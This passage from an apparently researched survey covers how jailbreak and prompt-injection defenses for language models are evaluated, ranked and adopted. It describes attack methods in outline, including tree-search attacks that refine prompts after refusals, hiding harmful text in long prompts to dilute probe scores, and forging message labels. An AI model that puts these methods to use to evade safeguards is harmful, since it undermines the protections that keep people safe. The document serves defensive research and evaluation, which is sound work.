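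*RATION* (2026), which presents another defense for agents, tests more thoroughly, allowing up to 200 runs per task. It tunes the attacks only to its own system and acknowledges that this may make the rival defenses look stronger than they are.

*CoDeL* (2026) reports that attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 18.9 percent of the time on AutoDojo, a ready-made suite, compared with the 96 percent that Nasr and colleagues reported. Both tests build on AgentDojo, but their setups differ, so attack strength doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is still large enough that a low attack success rate on one automated suite is weak evidence of robustness.

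Even a good automated check would be much better at rejecting defenses than at certifying them. Suppose 90 of 100 new defenses are breakable, and a check catches 21 percent of those, roughly the share of real defenses that the best agent broke in 2025. About 81 defenses would pass, and 88 percent of them would be breakable. If the check caught 80 percent, 28 would pass, and 64 percent of those would be breakable.

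Automated attacks by AI agents would be worth running on published defenses. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in model fees, so checking 100 conference submissions would cost less than $400 at those prices. Conferences could require this check, which would reduce the need for experts to review obviously broken work. *Claudini* proposes making attacks by agents the minimum standard for any claim of robustness.

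Outsiders would then have less reason to break weak defenses one by one. They would be more useful setting the threat model, designing the score, checking that successes are real and attacking the defenses that survive. Independent groups could also maintain the tests, since inventors who choose their own will be tempted to stop testing early. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a step in this direction by testing several kinds of defense for web-browsing agents, refining the attacks separately for each over up to ten rounds.

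### What a successful attack leaves open

A defense that a determined expert can break may still make attacks harder. In one contest challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4 percent succeeded against the MELON defense. If attempts were independent and the service banned an account after 20 failures, an attacker would have about a 90 percent chance of success without MELON and an 8 percent chance with it.

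This is only one task, and the people who attacked each version weren't equally skilled. With one GPT-5 setting, submissions succeeded slightly more often against MELON. An attacker can also practice on their own account and plant only the injection that works, so the victim's service may never receive the failed attempts.

Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack slightly doesn't make a defense more robust, even if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about a paper that claims robustness, but a company choosing between imperfect safeguards gets some value from stopping casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they call useful but limited. The company also has to consider how a safeguard affects ordinary tasks. PIGuard, the filter that held up best in Nasr and colleagues' tests, cut the share of these tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro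 completed from 74 to 39 percent.

Some critics object that real attackers don't have unlimited time and compute. Inventors can best answer this by stating a narrower threat model and testing against it. If a defense is only meant to stop an attacker with 100 queries, its inventors should say so, and evaluators should respect that limit. Carlini favors such papers but says reviewers tend to reject them, which encourages inventors to claim too much.

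Defenses for language models are also harder to test thoroughly. In his talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but didn't think anyone knew how to do this for language models. Even defining a score for "gave dangerous help" is hard. An unsuccessful attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language-model defense than for an image defense.

Outsiders can't apply the full method to closed systems. They can attack the finished product, as the team did with the proprietary Model Armor, but they usually can't read the design to find out what the defense relies on.

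## Independent measurement of deployed safeguards

Outsiders usually can't see how a commercial product is designed, but they can attack several products in the same way and compare the results. Customers and governments can't get that comparison from the developers' own figures, because each developer chooses its own attacks, harmful questions, number of attempts and rule for judging success. Even Anthropic's published figures for its two generations of classifiers weren't comparable with each other.

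*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the policy research group GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks, along with how often their safeguards block harmless prompts.

The industry consortium MLCommons has drafted a common protocol that gives each system a baseline safety grade, applies the same public jailbreaks to all of them and reports how far each one's safety performance drops. The drop can mislead on its own. If attacks raise one model's rate of harmful answers from 1 to 10 percent and another's from 40 to 45 percent, the second model has the smaller drop in safety but still gives harmful answers more than four times as often under attack.

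### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' flagship models, tested through their ordinary APIs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack used one of 23 core techniques to carry the harmful request and added a selection of the others, such as a persona or a text encoding, which allowed more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

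The test set had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and advanced in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on half.
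3. The remaining combinations faced all 72. The team called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of them.

The early stages probably eliminated few good attacks, because a combination that works on 75 percent of requests has about a 97 percent chance of passing the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
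|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. But the two methods mostly did well in the same domains, so even random search seems to be a decent guide to where a model is weak.

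The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so the ratios between models are more informative than the prices. FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain at $24. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for random search, not the expected price of a jailbreak, and a skilled attacker using other methods might pay less.

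### What a zero means

Suppose a share *p* of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. FAR.AI's result gives 95 percent confidence that the true share is below about 0.3 percent. If there were 100 million combinations, all equally likely to be drawn, there could still be up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Lowering the bound to 0.03 percent would take about 10,000 draws with no success.

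This bound applies only to attacks drawn the same way from the same 67 techniques. It doesn't cover the expert's 500 combinations, which weren't a random sample. Their failure shows that one good red-teamer, who wasn't tailoring the attacks to any particular model, found nothing.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. The zeros therefore don't measure how long an adaptive expert would need. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that expert testers broke every system they tried, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

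### Attacks that learn from refusals

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used some of the methods that FAR.AI left out. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. He used an uncensored open-weight model to write the attacks, which covered 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from insults and copyright to malware and child abuse.

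Fixed disguises, such as ciphers, succeeded on only 0.17 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. The strongest attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model wrote several versions of a prompt, read the target's replies and developed the most promising versions further. It succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent of requests to Fable 5.

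The tree search had an 11.4 percent success rate on cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model. The results are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for a single technique that worked on most requests in a domain, whereas Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request.

Part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 came from answering less often. It returned some text on 56 percent of attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7 and 10.1 percent. Not answering protects against misuse, but a model can get a good score by refusing too much, so GovAI's call for false-positive rates is sensible.

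The choice of attacks can also decide a ranking. On another leaderboard, *aiXamine* (2026), Grok 4 scored 97 and nearly 100 out of 100 for resisting two kinds of attack, close to Claude 4.5. Against a third kind, which revises its prompts when the model refuses, Grok 4 scored 23 and Claude 4.5 scored 96.

Franco's lab developed HackAgent, the software that ran the attacks, so the lab has some interest in showing that the software works. His strict rule for counting successes partly offsets this.

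### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public site with 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The chance is 1.4 percent for chemical and 2.9 percent for biological misuse for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

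The prompt injection scores are on a different scale. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. If attacks were independent, a 2.3 percent success rate over 15 attacks would mean less than 0.2 percent per attack. iAfrica also says that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which a score based on one attempt can't measure.

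Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests in which people attack anonymized models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts worked. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate varied by model, from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates depend on the judging rule, which can change between contests. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan accepted an exploit only if a panel of judges found that it worked in every test case for a given behavior. About 7 percent of submissions passed.

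Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it has close ties to the companies it ranks. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming, and it names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), the paper on one of its prompt injection contests. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's models do well on several of the tracker's tests.

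None of this shows that Gray Swan favored anyone, and NVIDIA's model did very badly despite the partnership. But Gray Swan keeps the benchmark questions private so they don't end up in training data. Outsiders can reuse the published results but can't easily check the tests behind them.

### What counts as a success

A program has to grade most answers in tests this large, and the choice of grader can greatly change the result. In Franco's study, one model flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged answer, and he counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0 percent of the same 6,840 answers, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5 percent.

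For one attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5 percent of the flagged answers, which gave a success rate of 7.7 percent. Without the panel, the rate would have been about 49 percent.

The table shows how the success rates (in percent) change with the number of judges who must agree. The rates combine results from tree search and one-shot persuasion, the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models.

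| Judges required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least three | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| At least four | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All five | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 does worst under the most lenient rule, and Fable 5.1 does worst under the stricter ones. Fable 5.1 was also tested against a newer attacker model than the other two, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

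When FAR.AI checked its grader against 600 answers labeled by people, the grader missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as jailbreaks. In biology it missed about a third. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67 percent and fall short of the three-quarters threshold. Among the expert's attacks, the grader identified 10 universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. Given its error rate, it may have missed some for the newer model, though the Grok 4.3 results show that it could detect them.

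#### The jailbreak tax

Timm and colleagues didn't directly check whether the answers they counted were accurate, and a harmful, detailed answer can still be wrong. Attackers often make a model work through a cipher or an elaborate role-play, which may leave it less able to solve the problem. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of performance the jailbreak tax in 2025. If the loss were large, counts of successful jailbreaks would overstate the danger.

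*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax still applies to stronger models. The team, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7 percent.

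Both findings can be right, because the tax depends on the model, the attack and the task. Weaker models often couldn't decode the ciphers, while stronger ones could. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack on deployed classifiers, adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2 percent. It also got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on three models, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from FAR.AI's zeros.

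The tax remains for harder work. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent. The main results also use the best of ten prompting methods for each jailbreak, so a less careful attacker would probably lose more. Still, Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate how useful its jailbroken models are, and its researchers recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

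### Bans, updates and payment

FAR.AI's first stage alone involved 60,000 attacks on each model (1,500 combinations times 40 requests). A developer that monitors accounts might ban an ordinary attacker long before that, so the jailbreak counts provide little evidence of how well monitoring and bans protect a model. A ban could also cut the evaluator's test short.

Developers can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, about two weeks after Anthropic added a new classifier. The same test in June might have gone differently. Evaluators could rerun a small, fixed set of attacks every few days to catch such changes. They would have to keep the set private, because a developer could otherwise block those exact prompts.

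Scores also go out of date quickly. By early December, all four models in FAR.AI's July table had newer models in their families, and Gray Swan had published reports, dated November 10 to 18, on five new models. A good result for one version may not carry over to the next, as Fable 5.1's higher rates suggest. FAR.AI plans to test each major release, and its automated random search suits this better than a contest that takes weeks to run.

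Developers are also often the evaluators' customers. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, and it had attacked earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Those attacks could have helped Anthropic's score without any favoritism, because they gave the company a chance to fix the kinds of flaws FAR.AI finds.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and developers, with no uniform rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess.

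Donations can create financial ties, as equity and contracts do. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the organization received no revenue directly from AI developers in 2025, but that 32 percent of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from donations by OpenAI employees. Readers of a leaderboard need similar figures about its operator, along with a list of the ranked companies that pay for private tests.

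## Defenses invented outside the labs, and their adoption

Outsiders also build defenses. The best-known ones come with public code, but it is hard to find out whether any developer uses them, because developers seldom describe their safeguards in detail. The public evidence of adoption comes in four strengths, from weakest to strongest:

1. A developer's researchers cite the defense. People also cite work they have rejected, so this shows little.
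2. A developer's staff test it.
3. A developer releases an open-weight model with the defense built in.
4. A developer confirms that a product uses it.

Where there is no such evidence, adoption is "not publicly known", though the defense may still be in use. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom worked for developers, broke three of the defenses described below, but employees who attack a defense for a research paper aren't necessarily considering it for a product.

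### SmoothLLM

The suffixes that GCG finds are fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10 percent of a suffix's characters could cut the attack's success rate below 1 percent. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, turned this into a defense with four steps:

1. Make several copies of the user's prompt and randomly change a few percent of the characters in each.
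2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge program decide whether each answer is harmful.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

Voting strengthens SmoothLLM only if its random changes usually disarm the attack, and otherwise makes the defense weaker. If the changes disarm an attack in each copy with 80 percent probability, a defense that uses ten copies and needs at least five harmless answers works 99.4 percent of the time. If that probability is only 40 percent, the defense works 37 percent of the time with ten copies and 24 percent with 20. SmoothLLM therefore works much better against attacks that depend on an exact string than against persuasion in ordinary English, which can survive a few typos.

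In the first results, using more than six copies cut GCG's success rate from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent on both. Using two copies cut it to 13.9 percent on Vicuna and 3.1 percent on Llama 2. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes natural-sounding jailbreaks for another, still worked about half as often as before on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Using ten copies requires running the model ten times for every request, and scrambling the text also makes ordinary questions harder to answer. With 5 percent of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday common sense fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoided this loss on another benchmark by answering the original prompt whenever no attack was detected by the vote. It is hard to see why that variant stays safe, since an attack that fails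 on the altered copies could still work on the original.

The defender can end up doing more computation than the attacker, although Robey and colleagues argue that most of the burden falls on the attacker because GCG needs 256,000 queries per suffix. An attacker can reuse a suffix, while the defender runs extra queries on every request from every customer. With ten copies of each prompt, the defender's extra queries would exceed the attacker's 256,000 after about 28,000 requests, which is very little traffic for a popular chatbot.

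*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random character changes with edits that preserve the prompt's meaning, because character changes reduce normal performance too much. It is not publicly known whether any developer has adopted either version.

### Circuit breakers

An attacker who gets past a model's refusal training can often still get the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense meant to disrupt the internal states that produce the answer. The team came from Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

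They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy through small add-on weights. Let **h₀** be the original model's activations on a harmful text and **h** the second copy's activations on the same text. Let **g₀** and **g** be the equivalents for a harmless text. Training minimizes this loss:

L = a × max(0, cos(**h**, **h₀**)) + b × ‖**g** − **g₀**‖

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the harmful activations away from their original direction until they reach a right angle, after which turning them further doesn't reduce the loss. The second term is the distance between the two models' activations on harmless text, so it penalizes any change there. At the start of training *b* is zero and all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the end *a* and *b* are equal.

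A model that already refuses harmful requests never enters the state that the researchers wanted to disrupt, so they deleted the requests from the harmful examples and trained on the answers alone.

In the first results, the average rate of harmful answers across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral 7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama 3 8B. Scores on capability tests fell by less than 1 percent. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 processor and added nothing to the cost of running the model.

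The defense raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless WildChat requests from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 percent of the same requests. But standards have since become much stricter. Cunningham and colleagues write that refusals and computing overhead limited how practical the first Constitutional Classifiers were as a product. Those classifiers raised refusals by only about a tenth as much as this defense did on Llama, though on a different sample.

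Gray Swan combined circuit breakers with other methods in Cygnet, its version of Llama 3, which gave harmful answers in only 0.8 percent of the same tests. The strongest public evidence about adoption by frontier developers is the test by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded. No frontier developer is publicly known to use circuit breakers in a product.

### Probes

For comparison, the circuit-breaker team also tried a much simpler defense, a probe like the one Anthropic later built into its second-generation classifiers. Researchers had used probes for years to study what models represent internally. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, academics in Montreal.

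A linear probe scores each token by multiplying the model's activations by learned weights and adding up the results. It then averages the scores over the text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

In the 2024 comparison, Zou and colleagues set the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Mistral's average rate of harmful answers across five tests was 80.6 percent with no defense, 19.0 percent with a linear probe, 14.3 percent with a slightly larger probe, and 11.2 percent with circuit breakers. The order was the same on Llama. The attackers didn't know about the probes, so the comparison somewhat favored the probes.

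Probes lost this contest but later did much better in industry. Kramár and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that their findings informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, so the developer itself has confirmed that a product uses the method. The probes they trained were about as accurate as a classifier built from Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that used probes first and sent only uncertain cases to Flash did better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

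Google DeepMind first had to solve a problem with long prompts. Suppose harmful tokens score +5, harmless ones score −1, and an average above zero raises an alarm. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones averages +2. If an attacker hides the same 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.94 and there is no alarm. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team instead designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, which in this example still scores +5.

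Anthropic's design also addresses the opposite problem, in which a single odd token sets off a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a sliding window during training, so that it raises an alarm only after several suspicious tokens in a row. They also found that probes and separate classifiers tend to catch different attacks, so the two are more useful together. The published evidence for this system is a month-long shadow deployment, which is a very realistic test but weaker evidence than Google's confirmation.

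### StruQ and SecAlign

Prompt injection needs a different kind of defense, because the injected command may be harmless in itself, and a filter for dangerous content would then miss it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé telling the model to print a score of 10.

StruQ, from the University of California, Berkeley, borrows the standard fix for injection attacks on databases, which is to send commands and data separately. A front end puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and deletes anything in the data that imitates a marker. The Berkeley team then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data field contains extra commands and the answer ignores them.

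On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2 percent, with little or no loss of quality. The success rate of an automated attack that uses a language model to refine its prompts fell from 97 to 9 percent, while GCG's fell only from 97 to 58 percent.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a joint project by Berkeley and Meta, attributes StruQ's remaining weakness to its training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer. In a two-category classifier, that would automatically lower the probability of the wrong one. But a language model can give countless answers, so the right answer can become more likely without the model becoming much less likely to obey the attacker.

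SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For example, the instruction asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer, *y*⁺, is a recipe, and the bad one, *y*⁻, is about yoga. A program can generate such pairs without human labelers. The loss is the standard one for direct preference optimization:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

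Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the original model's probability, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss falls to 0.22. On Llama 3 8B, SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8 percent.

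#### From Berkeley to a Meta release

The method then failed on a large model in a way its inventors had not seen on small ones. When *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. The training examples had always put the injected command at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's real request, and the model replied with nothing.

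The team, from Berkeley and Meta's research lab FAIR, made two changes. They put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, and they used the model's own earlier answers as training examples instead of answers from an outdated OpenAI model. The share of tasks completed rose to 84.5 percent, and standard injections succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent without the defense. The improvement over the undefended model is specific to this version of Llama, and the researchers can't fully explain it. On three other models, the defense slightly lowered the score.

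Meta-SecAlign takes no extra compute to run, and the team released the model's weights under a commercial license. It therefore counts as a developer release, though of a separate research model rather than the standard Llama. Whether any Meta product uses it is not publicly known. The inventors acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work. In their test, GCG succeeded 47.1 percent of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model, only slightly less often than against the original SecAlign.

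### Defenses from developers and joint teams

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) appeared about two months after StruQ. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes that models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. System messages from the application's developer rank above the user's messages, which rank above the output of tools. OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 to follow this ranking using artificial conflicts between the levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

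The StruQ team says the hierarchy generalizes its own two-level design and reports that OpenAI deployed the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that model providers now train models to follow such rankings. This makes the labels a target, since an attacker who can make a tool's output look like a user's message gains the user's authority. StruQ's front end addresses this by deleting forged markers.

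Deliberative alignment, also from OpenAI, trains a model to reason through what the company's written rules imply for each request. Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, *TAIS RFP* (2025), lists it beside circuit breakers as a promising alternative to adversarial training. OpenAI has a great advantage with this kind of defense because it writes the rules, trains the reasoning and can check the result on the same model.

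CaMeL, by Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, changes the system around the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's two-model design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it.

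Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. Using separate models to plan the task and read the notes would stop an attacker who has edited the notes from adding a step to the plan, but not from replacing the address with their own. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email before it is sent.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they use. It also finds that CaMeL's plans, which are written in a restricted form of Python, are hard to verify in advance because of features inherited from the full language. Google DeepMind helped invent CaMeL, but no product is publicly known to use it.

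### What decides adoption

The table compares the outside and joint defenses.

| Defense | Inventors | Cost in use | Strongest public evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | University of Pennsylvania | One model run per copy | Not publicly known |
| Circuit breakers | Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety | More refusals | Tested by developers' staff |
| StruQ | Berkeley | Very little | Tested by developers' staff |
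| SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign | Berkeley and Meta | No extra computing | Released by Meta as a separate open model |
| Probes | Montreal academics, then many groups | Almost none | Confirmed in Gemini |
| CaMeL | Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich | A second model and a set of policies | Co-invented by a developer; product use not publicly known |

False refusals are probably the most important obstacle to adoption. Unlike a first-stage probe, circuit breakers act inside the model, so a false alarm spoils the answer. If customers complain, a developer can adjust a probe's threshold in an afternoon but has to retrain circuit breakers to make them less sensitive. Meta-SecAlign is easier to adjust than circuit breakers, because a developer can blend the defended and undefended weights without further training.

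Delay and computing cost are major drawbacks of SmoothLLM. Running the copies of a prompt in parallel would reduce the delay but not the cost. The service also couldn't start showing the user an answer until it had finished all the copies and counted the votes.

A defense also has to work alongside the developer's other training. SecAlign seemed to do little harm to small models but made a large one useless as an agent. Meta-SecAlign's inventors switched off the reasoning mode of the one reasoning model they tested, and they expect reasoning models to need a different method, based on reinforcement learning. Probes avoid most of these problems because they don't change the model, but a developer has to train new ones for each new model.

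Companies seem to give less weight than they should to evidence that a defense withstands strong attackers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and Google deployed probes anyway. This is reasonable because probes take little compute and are one layer among several, but it means that a defense's record against the best attackers is a poor guide to whether a company will use it.

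Working with a developer appears to help more than founding a company. Gray Swan could put circuit breakers into its own model, but that didn't lead to any confirmed use by a frontier lab. Sizhe Chen, first author on the SecAlign papers, had posts at both Berkeley and Meta, and the joint team could train a model large enough to expose the flaw, then fix the flaw. These are only two cases, and probes spread without a developer partnership or a company behind them.

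### Quiet borrowing or poor fit?

OpenAI seems at least as likely to have invented the instruction hierarchy independently as to have copied it from StruQ. The two designs are similar and StruQ was published first, which makes them the best example of outsiders supplying ideas that labs may then rebuild without saying so. But StruQ came out only two months earlier, a short time to copy an idea, train a model and write a paper. OpenAI had also been using special tokens to mark where each message came from before StruQ, as Chen and colleagues note, and separating commands from data is decades old in computer security.

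The work on probes counts against this reading. Kramár and colleagues name the source of each design they started from, including outside research and a method from Anthropic, a direct competitor. They also cite the circuit-breaker paper, but as an example of a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier probe research. Companies may borrow methods without publishing that they did, so the reading could still be true of other safeguards.

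The other reading is that most outside defenses were never suited to production. This describes SmoothLLM well, and probably the original circuit breakers. Some developers may also have little need for outside help with agents. When the Meta-SecAlign team ran standard injections on AgentDojo, 0.2 percent succeeded against GPT-5 and 1.9 percent against the team's own model. On a simpler test with unrelated commands hidden in text, however, GPT-5 followed 52.6 percent and Meta-SecAlign 4.0 percent. The team warns that these aren't like-for-like comparisons, but the results suggest that an outside method could still help.

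The poor fit of outside defenses explains more of the public record than quiet borrowing by developers does, though poor fit can sometimes be fixed. SecAlign proved unusable when tested on a large agent, but two fairly simple changes to the training data fixed most of the damage. Few academic groups can run that test on a 70-billion-parameter model. Developers could help by publishing which outside defenses they have tried and how each affected refusals, speed and ordinary tasks, even if they didn't disclose what they used instead.

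## Whether outsiders should publish more attacks

Outsiders can publicly demonstrate that they have broken a product, but they may never find out whether a developer uses a defense they invented. Most researchers in this debate accept that some attack research is useful. They disagree about how much the next attack paper adds and what the researchers could have done instead.

### The case for attacks

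Developers can't fix flaws they don't know about, and outsiders can find many kinds of flaw with an ordinary account. Published attacks also discourage people from overstating how well their defenses work. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked almost perfect in their inventors' own tests. Buyers and regulators likewise have only the developer's word that a commercial product is robust until someone independent attacks it.

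Schwinn and colleagues compare academics to "white-hat" hackers, who break into systems to make them more secure. A developer has to balance robustness against usefulness, and a safety startup may be selling the defense it tests. Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics have neither problem, although this is less true of those who also work for a company.

Attack research sometimes shows that a threat is smaller than people thought. One example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that participants share when they train a model together. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites surveys which found that these attacks often work best in conditions very favorable to the attacker, and that some are weaker than earlier papers suggested.

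### The case against another jailbreak

These arguments support attack research in general, but not necessarily another jailbreak of a model known to be breakable. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando says that jailbreak research has become a new ImageNet competition, referring to the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for higher scores. His example of a typical paper uses a variation on a known method to raise the success rate by 5 percent on models already known to be vulnerable.

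Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker takes over a program by sending it more data than it has room for. After a famous paper explained the technique, researchers didn't write hundreds more about further overflows. The important later papers introduced fundamentally new ways to exploit the weakness or protections against it. Rando also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors, which suggests they learned little from the successors. Even *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which presents a new attack method, cites his view that merely finding a jailbreak does little for safety research.

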